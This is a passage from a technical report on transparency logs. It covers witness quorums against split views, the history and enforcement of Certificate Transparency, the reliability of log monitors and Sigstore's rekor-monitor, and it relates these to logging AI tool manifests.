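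They also built a registry called Mog on top of this, which lets people check the complete history of their own entries without reading everybody else's. With a log of tool manifests, the tide service could use this to find out whether someone had briefly listed a different manifest under its name and then switched back. The time and data needed depend on how often the registry publishes a new version. Checking a year's history took about a tenth of a second and 5.5 MB with hourly versions, but 3.6 minutes and 9.7 GB with a version every second. Mog's guarantee holds only if something else rules out split views, because otherwise an entry's owner might be checking a branch that nobody else sees.

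### How many witnesses would have to cheat?

If clients accept a checkpoint only when k out of n witnesses have signed it, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures between them. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both, which an honest witness never does.

If clients require signatures from 7 of 10 witnesses, any two sets of seven share at least 14 − 10 = 4 witnesses, so the operator needs at least four dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted. Four are also enough if the operator can divide the honest ones. The four sign both checkpoints, three honest witnesses see and sign only the first, and the other three see and sign only the second, so each checkpoint has seven signatures.

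A higher threshold makes cheating harder but leaves less room for witnesses to be offline. With ten witnesses, the trade-off is:

| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both branches | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If clients required only five of ten signatures, an operator could show each branch to a different five witnesses and get both signed, even if all ten witnesses were honest. Requiring seven of ten fits the rule that Meiklejohn and colleagues use, in which up to F of 3F + 1 witnesses may be dishonest and clients require 2F + 1 signatures. With ten witnesses, F is 3. If three dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all seven honest witnesses have to be online for the log to make progress, which is why Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider larger groups with a smaller share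 of dishonest witnesses.

The arithmetic holds only if everyone uses the same list of witnesses and the same rule. If hosts required seven signatures but monitors required none, the operator could show the victim's branch to all ten witnesses and give monitors an unsigned public branch. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore prove their result for a client and a keeper of a full copy of the log who rely on the same witnesses. The witnesses must also be independent. If one company ran four of the ten, or one software flaw exposed the keys of four, those four would be enough for a split view.

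### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Few log operators could recruit ten witnesses on their own, so developers have been building shared witness networks that serve many logs. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes an effort to start a global network with a system named ArmoredWitness.

Two specifications from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic standards, allow different logs and witnesses to work together. *tlog witness* defines how a log operator submits a checkpoint with a consistency proof and gets a cosignature back. It is meant for large numbers of logs that rarely change, and many logs of tool manifests would fit that description. *tlog cosignature* defines the signature and explains that clients can prevent split views by requiring a quorum of cosignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

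Several organisations run witnesses, but in the first half of 2026 much of the service was still on trial. Google's TrustFabric team was running staging witnesses (public trial versions) and preparing one for production, according to transparency.dev. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that they may well run into bugs and that its uptime alerts don't page anyone. IPng Networks, in *Certificate Transparency*, lists a staging witness, and a testing witness that it promises to support until December 2029. It publishes keys for a conventional signature scheme and for ML-DSA, which is designed to resist quantum computers. All three take their lists of logs from witness-network.org, where the operator of a new log can apply to have it witnessed.

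### Publishing checkpoints on a shared ledger

An operator can also post every checkpoint to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Clients then accept only checkpoints that appear there. If everyone reads the same ledger, the operator cannot give a victim a checkpoint that others don't see.

Meiklejohn and colleagues list three examples. Catena stores checkpoints in Bitcoin's blockchain, EthIKS uses Ethereum, and Keybase, a service that linked people's online accounts to their encryption keys, posted the root of its tree to Stellar. Like witnessing, using a ledger this way prevents split views instead of detecting them later. Clients have to trust the ledger's rules for reaching agreement, and they need a reliable way to read it. If a client reads the ledger through a single server, that server can show it false contents. Reading checkpoints doesn't have to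 reveal which log entry a client is interested in, but the server can see that the client is using that log.

Meiklejohn and colleagues object to relying on an outside system, particularly one they consider highly inefficient. A small group of witnesses can serve the same purpose with a much simpler system, but someone has to choose the witnesses, while an established ledger already has participants.

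### Split views in practice

Operators have signed conflicting checkpoints, but the cases that have been explained were accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, four of which involved inconsistent checkpoints. In 2016 an operator used a real log's key for a test log, and in 2017 an operator botched a database recovery. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live log's storage, which affected two logs.

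Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) that the log of the security company Venafi was returning a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one he had recorded there. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) describes two inconsistent checkpoints that the operator signed about two hours apart. An operator cannot repair such a conflict, because the signatures are permanent, and has to restart the log with a new key.

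A log can serve two different checkpoints without creating a split view, because an older and a newer checkpoint can belong to the same branch. McGee (2024) noticed in January that a log kept alternating between newer and older checkpoints, and suspected that its servers were out of sync (*get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024 ?*). A consistency proof would show whether two such checkpoints belong to the same branch.

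Ayer's list includes one stolen signing key, which a thief could have used to create a false branch, but he does not record that anyone did. The list contains no case of an operator deliberately keeping a chosen victim on a separate branch, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Ayer caught Venafi because the log gave conflicting answers to the same observer. If an operator had shown a false branch only to the victim, Ayer would have had nothing to compare. Probably nobody else would have noticed either, with gossip hardly deployed and Chrome checking one connection in 10,000.

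## Why was Certificate Transparency adopted?

Browsers made little use of gossip to compare their views of the logs, but by 2025 Chrome, Apple's software and desktop Firefox all rejected ordinary website certificates that lacked evidence of logging. This came fourteen years after the break-in that exposed the problem, and for about half that time most certificate authorities could ignore the logs without much penalty.

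### A break-in without a reliable record

In June 2011 an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted. Browsers usually accept a certificate for any website from any authority on their list, so whoever controlled DigiNotar's servers could impersonate Google. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the events for the Dutch government. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July created the first false certificate. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the damage.

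DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate that covered Google's subdomains. Somebody posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, after attackers had used it for weeks to intercept traffic. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The investigators also identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out other false certificates. Some servers held serial numbers that matched none of DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could separate the honest certificates from the false ones, the only safe course was to revoke them all and remove the affected authorities from software makers' lists.

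If browsers had refused certificates that weren't in a public log, Google could have found one there that it never requested, and the investigators would have had a list of certificates that the intruder couldn't edit. The log would not have kept the intruder out.

Chrome's one defence was a built-in list of the public keys of Google's own websites. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) credits these keys with helping users discover the attack. Other organisations could ask Google to add their keys, but Ristić (2016) explains that maintaining the list by hand was slow and could not cover the whole web.

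### A small penalty for not logging

The 2013 specification of Certificate Transparency offered protection for every website, but it did not require certificate authorities to participate. According to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), few certificates appeared in the logs at first, and these came mainly from Google and GoDaddy. Authorities had reasons not to participate, including privacy, security and business concerns. For example, a public log shows competitors who an authority's customers are.

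Google started with extended validation (EV) certificates, which an authority issues after extra checks on the organisation behind a website. Chrome showed the organisation's name in the address bar for websites with these certificates. In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would stop showing the name if the authority had not logged the certificate, though the website would still load. The rule took effect in January 2015.

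Even so, most authorities waited until the month before the deadline to start putting SCTs, the logs' signed promises, into their EV certificates, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019), the most detailed study of the rollout. To protect websites that already had EV certificates, Google gave Chrome a list of older certificates that were in the logs but contained no SCTs. At first this list preserved the name display on more than 70% of EV connections. A year later it was needed for only about 7%.

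Some authorities missed the deadline or got the details wrong. In 2015, Netcraft's *Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome* found new certificates with no SCTs, too few SCTs, or malformed signatures. Verizon Cybertrust, a group of authorities, left SCTs out of 8,550 of the 8,556 EV certificates that Stark and colleagues found from it between January 2015 and July 2018. Losing a name in the address bar apparently did not persuade every authority to comply, though no more than 4% of EV connections lost it at any point.

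### The certificates Symantec overlooked

The EV rule soon exposed a mistake at Symantec, a security company that ran several certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version that an authority sends to a log to obtain SCTs before issuing the final certificate. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that Google had found the pre-certificate in the logs. It came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think that users were at risk.

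After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found several more in the logs with a few minutes of work. After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered.

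As with DigiNotar, Symantec's account was incomplete, but this time outsiders could check it against the logs. The logs revealed only part of the problem because Chrome required logging only for EV certificates. Google therefore demanded that Symantec log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, or risk warnings in Google's products. In its incident report, Symantec accepted that logging could be effective when domain owners monitor the logs.

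That requirement caused certificate errors on several large public websites. Symantec let customers hide full domain names from the logs, an option meant for private internal domains. These websites had chosen it by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. In the week ending 9 September 2016, Certificate Transparency problems made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome. The figure was 0.3% by mid-October, after most of the affected websites had fixed the problem.

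Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. According to *Apple Program Updates* (Spann and Basile, 2018), Apple first rejected those issued before 1 June 2016 or after 1 December 2017, and required evidence of logging for the rest. Google's logging rule for Symantec began on 1 June 2016, so Apple could initially keep accepting certificates from a period with a public record.

### One date for every new certificate

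In October 2016 the Chrome team told certificate authorities that, starting in October 2017, Chrome would reject any new public certificate that didn't meet its logging policy. In *Announcement*, Sleevi (2016) invited them to raise objections within three months. Doug Beattie of the authority GlobalSign replied that losing the EV display was a small penalty for some customers, but having a certificate rejected was much more severe.

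Bruce Morton of Entrust, another certificate authority, asked how customers could keep domain names private. Logging a certificate reveals the names it covers, which can include those of a company's internal servers. Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Chrome, suggested two options. A company could use a private certificate authority that browsers don't trust by default, or turn off the logging check for particular addresses on devices it managed. The Chrome team did not accept certificates with partly hidden names.

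The date then slipped by six months. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, explained that the delay would help other browser makers prepare, encourage sturdier logs, and give companies time to set up the controls they needed. The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018. O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, told certificate authorities that a website with an unlogged certificate would get a full-page warning, but that certificates issued earlier would keep working.

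The approaching enforcement date prompted authorities to test their systems. In March 2018 Beattie reported that some of GlobalSign's SCTs were invalid because its software sometimes arranged the contents of the pre-certificate and final certificate in different orders. GlobalSign expected to fix this before enforcement began. Around the same time, the authority Let's Encrypt started adding SCTs to all its new certificates automatically, according to Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory*.

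Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* concludes that Chrome's market share made logging effectively compulsory. No general rule obliged authorities to log certificates, but few websites could accept being unreachable in Chrome. Apple followed with a rule that certificates issued after 15 October 2018 must have between two and five embedded SCTs, depending on how long the certificate was valid.

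Firefox took much longer. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced in February that version 135 would require SCTs, essentially two per certificate. Website operators didn't need to do anything if their sites already worked in Chrome and Safari. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, derived its list of logs from Google's, so it did not have to choose its own.

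### How much did it break?

Stark and colleagues studied whether these rules had disrupted the web. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, which delivers websites for their owners, so they had a stake in the system they were assessing. But they had data that few outsiders could get. They combined usage statistics from Chrome, error reports from users who had agreed to send them, Google's scans of three large sets of websites, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

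In the week ending 1 February 2018, three months before the general rule, 63.2% of the encrypted connections they examined already complied with Chrome's policy. To find out why, they looked for features that could explain each compliant website's adoption:

| Possible reason | 10,000 most popular sites | Sites visited by Chrome users | Sites in the HTTP Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare obtained and logged the certificate | 42.4% | 26.6% | 42.5% |
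| Symantec issued the certificate | 26.8% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| The site used an EV certificate | 13.4% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| GlobalSign issued the certificate | 10.3% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

The categories overlap. For example, Symantec also sold EV certificates. GlobalSign began adding SCTs to all its certificates in late 2017 because of Chrome's upcoming rule. Chrome's requirements, existing or announced, could therefore account for at most about half of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. Cloudflare mostly logged certificates without any browser requiring it.

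Enforcement of the general rule began in late July 2018. In the week ending 2 September, 42.6% of connections had to comply, and 99.5% of those did. Because these figures count connections, they give popular websites more weight. Of the ten websites that caused the most errors, none supplied any SCTs and eight were government sites.

That week, users clicked through 49.0% of warnings about missing or invalid SCTs, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. On the help forum, people disabled antivirus software or reset their settings to try to fix the problem. In 19% of the threads, users said that the site worked in another browser or that they would use one instead. Many of these posts concerned a 2016 bug in Chrome that produced false warnings on correctly logged sites, but they still show that a browser risks losing users if it enforces a rule before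 its competitors do.

### Why browsers gave up key pinning

At the time, Google was also promoting HTTP public key pinning, another defence against false certificates. It let a website tell visiting browsers to remember which public keys its certificates could use. If a false certificate later used a different key, the browser would refuse to connect. This extended Chrome's built-in protection to any website that wanted it, and it didn't require a log or people to read one.

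But an owner who lost a pinned key or prepared a renewal badly could lock out returning visitors. *Chrome 68 is deprecating HPKP* describes how this happened to Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers, which had asked browsers to remember its keys for 365 days. When it replaced an expiring certificate, browsers that still held the old pins rejected the new certificate, though it was valid. An attacker who briefly controlled a website could also lock out visitors by pinning keys that the owner didn't have.

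In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) proposed removing the feature from Chrome. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* cites very low adoption and the danger of such lockouts, and recommends that developers instead use a setting that requires SCTs. The built-in pins were to stay until Chrome required logging for every public certificate, including old ones.

Chrome's decision put pressure on Firefox. dbaron pointed out to fellow Mozilla developers, in *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, that Firefox would be the only browser engine left with HPKP, so its users would see errors that Chrome users didn't. Firefox switched HPKP off in version 72, after Keeler (2019) proposed this in *intent to unship*.

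Stark and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to who had to do the work. Each website owner had to set up pinning, which was notoriously hard to do correctly, whereas one certificate authority could add SCTs for all its customers. Mistakes with logging also did less lasting harm, because a website could obtain a new certificate or supply new SCTs, while wrong pins stayed in visitors' browsers until they expired. The comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

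### Keeping the logs running

Compulsory logging made websites dependent on the log operators. Apple accepts a log only if it is available 99% of the time and never shows conflicting versions of its tree. Chrome has similar rules and also checks that operators add certificates promptly. Stark and colleagues describe three ways in which it could retire a log that broke them:

- After an ordinary operational failure, Chrome could freeze the log. It would keep accepting the log's old SCTs but no new ones, so users would notice nothing.
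- After a security incident, it could disqualify the log. An existing certificate would keep working if it also contained SCTs from other logs in good standing.
- After an irreparable failure, such as the theft of the log's signing key, it could reject all the log's SCTs. By the time of the study Chrome had done this once, to a log that almost nobody used.

Chrome disqualified Venafi's log in 2017 because of the conflicting checkpoints that Ayer found in it. After an outage at Amazon's cloud service, Venafi had published a new version of the log from an out-of-date backup. The disqualification affected fewer than 2,000 certificates, by one estimate, partly because the conflict was discovered early.

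The failure of a different pair of logs could have done far more damage. In February 2018, losing both Google's Pilot log and one of Symantec's would have invalidated certificates on 458 of the 10,000 most popular websites, about 12% of those that complied with Chrome's policy. Requiring SCTs from several logs gave little protection if many certificate authorities chose the same logs.

Chrome required new logs to pass a trial period before it would accept them, and the trial caught some mistakes in time. Cloudflare's new logs published two mutually consistent checkpoints, but the operators could not produce the matching certificates. They recovered the missing data from a second store. Another bug led them to write two independent versions of the software and compare the results before publishing anything.

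Closing a log could be difficult even when nothing had gone wrong. When operators planned in 2019 to shut some down, Basile (2019) warned in *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* that critical Apple services depended on logging. Devices running certain older versions of Apple's software would connect to these services only if the server's certificate had SCTs from a log they recognised.

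Log operators can also miss the deadline set by the merge delay. In June 2025, in the discussion of Keeler's announcement, developer Pierre Barre wrote that logs struggled with 24-hour deadlines and suffered outages. Barre's software, CompactLog, adds the certificate to the tree before it signs the SCT, so there is no deadline to miss. Barre reported that it handled 3,000 to 4,000 certificates a second and answered 99% of requests in under a second. These figures weaken the original case for giving certificate authorities a promise of inclusion instead of a proof.

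### Putting the log inside the certificate

Quantum computers are another reason for browser makers to redesign the system. A future quantum computer could break the signatures that certificates use today, and the replacements are much larger. A website already sends several signatures when a browser connects, including one for each SCT, so simply replacing them would slow connections.

In February 2026, Google (2026) announced that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept traditional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures. Google is instead helping to develop Merkle Tree Certificates, the draft design that builds the inclusion proof into the certificate. Trzupek (2026) explains in *A Hands-On Implementation of Merkle Tree Certificates for the Post-Quantum Web* that this saves space because one signature from an authority can cover millions of certificates. Under this design, an authority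 could not issue a valid certificate without logging it.

Cloudflare and Chrome were already testing the design on live connections when Google made its announcement. The next phase is due in the first quarter of 2027 and would make public certificates of this kind available, according to VPN Central's *Google Chrome Moves to Merkle Tree Certificates for Quantum‑Safe HTTPS*. SecurityBrief reports that Google will invite organisations to help start this phase only if they had a usable Certificate Transparency log in Chrome before February 2026. In the third quarter of 2027, Chrome would add a separate list of authorities for the new certificates and keep the existing list.

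Websites therefore still rely on ordinary certificates and SCTs in late 2026. If the plan succeeds, smaller certificates will give websites a practical reason to adopt logging, apart from catching false certificates.

### Which causes mattered most?

The best-supported explanation is that browsers could refuse certificates that weren't logged. Certificate authorities logged few certificates while logging was voluntary. Most began logging EV certificates just before Chrome's deadline, and GlobalSign extended logging to all its certificates because of Chrome's next deadline. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* likewise attributes enforcement to Google's control of a large part of the browser market. The drawback, according to *Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023), is that only a few browser makers can act when a log exposes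 a dishonest authority.

The browsers' refusal worked because others could meet their demands on the website owner's behalf. Certificate authorities did much of this work, and delivery companies such as Cloudflare also did a good deal. In February 2018, 48% of the SCTs that Chrome received came directly from web servers rather than inside certificates, and a small number of large organisations accounted for most of these.

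The staged dates explain the lack of disruption better than they explain adoption itself. When Symantec's customers hid their domain names by mistake, the rule covered only one company's certificates, and there was time to correct the error before the rule applied to everyone. Emily Stark told a conference in 2019 that users had barely noticed the rollout, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers review CT adoption and pitfalls at this year's IEEE Symposium*.

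The effect of money on adoption is harder to isolate. Google ran many of the early logs, and until 2022 Chrome required an SCT from a Google log. Cloudflare, DigiCert, Symantec and others also ran logs. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread widely without investment from large companies, but their data cannot show whether paying for logs mattered more than Chrome's rules or Cloudflare's decision to log its customers' certificates.

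Browsers could also adopt the system without using most of it, which helped. Checking an SCT typically took Chrome about a millisecond. Firefox's developers had once questioned whether the security benefits justified the effort, and a performance problem delayed their experimental version for over a year. Asked in 2025 how Mozilla had overcome such criticism, Dana Keeler largely agreed that the design was complicated for the relatively weak protection it gave in practice. Keeler explained that Firefox could leave out the complicated part and treat each SCT as another signature on the certificate.

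## Who reads the logs, and what do they miss?

A browser that treats an SCT as just another signature to check will accept a false certificate with valid SCTs as readily as a genuine one. Protection therefore depends on someone finding the false certificate in the logs and realising that it is false.

After a monitor downloads and checks a log's new entries, it extracts the website names from each certificate, compares them with the names it watches, and alerts the owner when one matches. A monitor that watches `example.com` also has to report certificates for `mail.example.com` and for `*.example.com`, a wildcard that covers every name one level down.

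If a thief changed the tide service's description, a monitor of a manifest log could report that a new version of `tide_times` appeared at three on Tuesday morning, but not whether the service's developers had written it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* points out a similar limit for certificates, where whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the website's owner knows. An alert is therefore useful only if someone who knows which changes were authorised receives it and acts on it.

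### The cost of reading everything

Anyone may run a monitor, and the designers of Certificate Transparency expected some website owners to run their own. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated how much data an owner would have had to process in 2018. The 50 working logs for publicly trusted certificates held 2.77 billion entries, including many duplicates, and took up about 15 TB. An owner who cared only about Chrome could have monitored just nine of Google's logs, because Chrome then required at least one SCT from a Google log. But those nine were growing by about 5 million entries, or 28 GB, a day.

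The volume has risen since: *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 million new entries a day in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018. Most owners therefore rely on monitors run by other organisations. Some let people search for a website's certificates, some send alerts, and a few do both. According to the Certificate Transparency project's timeline, the free search site crt.sh opened in September 2015, and Facebook announced a free monitor in December 2016.

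### How complete are the answers?

Li and colleagues searched five monitors for all the unexpired certificates of 6,000 websites. In October 2018 they searched for the 1,000 most popular websites, and in January 2019 for 5,000 less popular ones. They had no complete list to check the results against, so they combined the five monitors' results for each website and counted what each monitor had left out. This method could not detect a certificate that all five missed.

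Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 4,000 websites every day for 52 days in early 2020, adding a sixth monitor, run by Entrust. They collected 964,050 different certificates. The table shows the share of certificates each monitor failed to return. The first two columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, and the last two from the counts by Sun and colleagues.

| Monitor | 1,000 most popular websites, 2018 | Least popular group, 2019 | Missing on at least one day, 2020 | Missing every day, 2020 |
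|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | not tested | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The worst figures come largely from a few very large websites. In 2020 Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search. The gaps this limit caused were all at 22 websites and made up three-quarters of Entrust's total. In 2018 SSLMate missed nearly half the certificates of the most popular websites, but its answers were incomplete for only 164 of the 982 websites that had any certificates. It refused to search four domains, including amazonaws.com, under which Amazon's cloud customers have their own names. For small websites, three of the five monitors missed less than 1%.

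Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, rejects the earlier study's conclusions. He was replying to Kimura (2023), who had asked a mailing list in *Reliability of Monitors* whether anyone had a remedy for the gaps. Ayer said that when he corresponded with one of the researchers in 2019, the researchers were reading only the first page of multi-page answers and counting certificates that browsers would have rejected anyway. He also said that they could not name any valid certificate SSLMate had actually lost, and that anyone could pay to search the huge domains. He acknowledges that they corrected some of this before publishing.

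Ayer is defending his own product, but the later data partly support him. SSLMate eventually returned every certificate in the 2020 test. In 79% of its gaps, it reported an internal error, so a user would have known the answer was incomplete.

Facebook's gaps are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own test websites, so this time they knew what each monitor should return. The other four monitors returned all 102 within eight hours, while Facebook's still lacked 21 after about four weeks. Sun and colleagues later traced most of the missing certificates in their own test to a fault that dropped or repeated certificates between pages of results. Facebook fixed the fault after the researchers reported it, but then limited each search to the 10,000 oldest certificates, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired ones.

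An attacker could exploit such faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although website names are not, so they could have requested a false certificate for "ExAmPlE.com", and an owner who searched for "example.com" would not have found it.

Monitors could take days to return the certificates they eventually found. Log operators usually added certificates within minutes, so the monitors caused most of the delay. Nearly all the late certificates turned up within two days at Google and SSLMate, six days at crt.sh and fifteen days at Censys. Entrust took 34 days to return 99% of the new certificates it eventually found.

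Certificate Transparency has no built-in way to check on monitors, so Sun and colleagues propose that volunteers or companies run "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the results. Their prototype checked one website with all six monitors in under three minutes, downloading about 1.2 MB. To filter out irrelevant results, it ignored certificates that only one or two monitors had returned, unless they were very new or very short-lived. This rule could also discard a false certificate that an attacker had hidden from the other monitors, though all 94 certificates it discarded in the trial had harmless explanations.

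These figures are old, and Google had closed its search service by the time the second study appeared. Both studies tested searches, not alerts. Faults in collecting or reading certificates would probably affect alerts too, but limits on how much a search returns might not.

### Eighteen months of certificates for 1.1.1.1

A complete and accurate log is no help if nobody acts on it, as Cloudflare discovered in 2025. The company runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a detailed timeline.

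Fina put the certificates in public logs. It revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. Revoking a certificate does not remove it from the logs, so anyone could have found the first one from 18 February 2024. Public discussion began more than eighteen months later, on 1 September 2025, with a post on the technology forum Hacker News.

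Over the next two days, two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's security reporting programme, but the staff who sorted the reports misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which declared an incident 69 minutes later. The same day, Youfu Zhang (2025) published the details of three still-valid certificates in *Incident Report*.

By the next day, readers of Zhang's report had also found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. One reader described the method as "a glance through" Censys.

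Fina had not noticed either. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains on Fina's behalf that staff had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong addresses. Fina's internal audits sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. Fina also issued certificates without running the software that certificate authorities use to catch errors in them, because it had trouble setting the software up.

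Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch the problem, since it operates logs and sells a service that includes alerts about new certificates. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare obtains too many certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. It had also left the alerts off for some of its own domains because they were so noisy.

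The noise matters for tool manifests because developers often revise descriptions. A publisher that receives an alert for each of its own edits has the same reason to switch alerts off. To avoid this, a monitor would need to recognise the edits the publisher expected.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple and Mozilla software did not. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up website addresses do not require SCTs, so an attacker who controlled Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and still used them against those programs.

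### Who watches the software logs?

Software developers face a similar task. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, records each signature in a public log called Rekor, along with the signer's identity, such as an email address or a code repository. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and signs a malicious release, the signature appears in Rekor under the maintainer's identity, and the maintainer is the person most likely to know that it should not be there.

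Sigstore offers a program called rekor-monitor for monitoring transparency logs. *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* explains how to run it automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub. The maintainer adds a short configuration file that lists the identities to watch. In its example, the program runs every hour, checks that the log has only grown since the last saved checkpoint, and searches for entries under those identities. If it finds any, it can open an issue on GitHub or send an email.

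The rekor-monitor tool was still maturing at the end of 2025. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security firm's work to get it ready for production, funded by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The firm added support for the newest version of Rekor and made irrelevant entries easier to filter out. But maintainers still had to set up a monitor themselves, and a service where they could subscribe to alerts was only a possible next step. Developers using the Go programming language already had such a service, GopherWatch, which notifies them when somebody publishes a new version of a module. Red Hat has built rekor-monitor into its own signing product, so companies that run a private log can check it continuously.

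Nobody seems to have published a count of how many maintainers use such tools. The closest evidence is *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 17 security practitioners at 13 companies. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in pilot projects. The practitioners said very little about monitoring the log or about witnesses, and one of the few comments was a complaint about the effort of monitoring. The researchers suggest that practitioners either have not started monitoring or do not realise how much the system depends on it.

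Seventeen people are too few to estimate a rate, and someone who doesn't mention monitoring may still do it. On the other hand, Kalu and colleagues recruited many of them through contacts in software signing, so ordinary maintainers probably know less about it. A follow-up survey might have helped, but five months of requests to the Sigstore community produced only seven usable responses.

People other than the maintainer often catch malicious packages. OpenSSF reports that most malicious packages end up in the public database OSV.dev within three days of release, and advises users of the JavaScript registry npm to install only updates that are at least three days old. This gives others time to examine a release before it reaches most users. The maintainer doesn't have to read a log for this to work, but somebody has to recognise the harm from the package itself. A maintainer can object to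 a release just because it is unauthorised, even if the code looks harmless.

### Who pays, and who benefits?

A false certificate endangers a website's visitors, but they can't tell that it is false. They depend on the website's owner to watch the logs, and the owner usually depends on a monitor that somebody else pays for. Sectigo, a company that sells certificates, runs crt.sh, a monitor that anyone can use. Even Cloudflare used it to investigate the Fina certificates. Three weeks later, Cloudflare added a Certificate Transparency dashboard to Radar, its public site for internet statistics.

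Owners who use a free monitor have little right to demand a particular quality of service. Matt Palmer wrote in the thread Kimura started that owners who want complete results should get a contract that promises them. Commercial monitoring can be inexpensive. Sun and colleagues calculated that, beyond a free allowance, searching for one domain cost about $0.002 at SSLMate and $0.04 at Censys. The greater expense is probably the time of someone who knows which certificates the organisation requested, and Cloudflare, despite its resources, had not devoted enough of that time to the task.

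When a software maintainer notices a false release, the companies that install the package benefit, but it is the maintainer who has to watch the log. OpenSSF's funding for rekor-monitor makes alerts easier to set up, though a maintainer still has to read them.

A log of tool manifests would probably be much easier to read in full than the certificate logs. Kraishan's scan of the public MCP registry covered 14,353 servers, so even if every server changed its tools daily, the log would grow at a tiny fraction of the rate of the certificate logs. A small publisher could then run its own monitor instead of trusting someone else's search results.

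## How did software logs change the design?

In Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to the log, browsers check the log's signed promises to include them, and website owners have to watch for certificates that should not have been issued. Developers who later built logs for software kept the Merkle tree but divided the work differently. In the log for Go, a programming language from Google, publishers don't have to do anything or even know that the log exists.

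### One hash for each version

Developers use Go's build tool, the `go` command, to download the code modules their projects need. The tool saves a hash of each module version in a file named `go.sum` and rejects any later download that doesn't match. This is called pinning. It doesn't protect the first download, because there is no saved hash to check it against. An attacker who controls that download can get the tool to pin the wrong hash.

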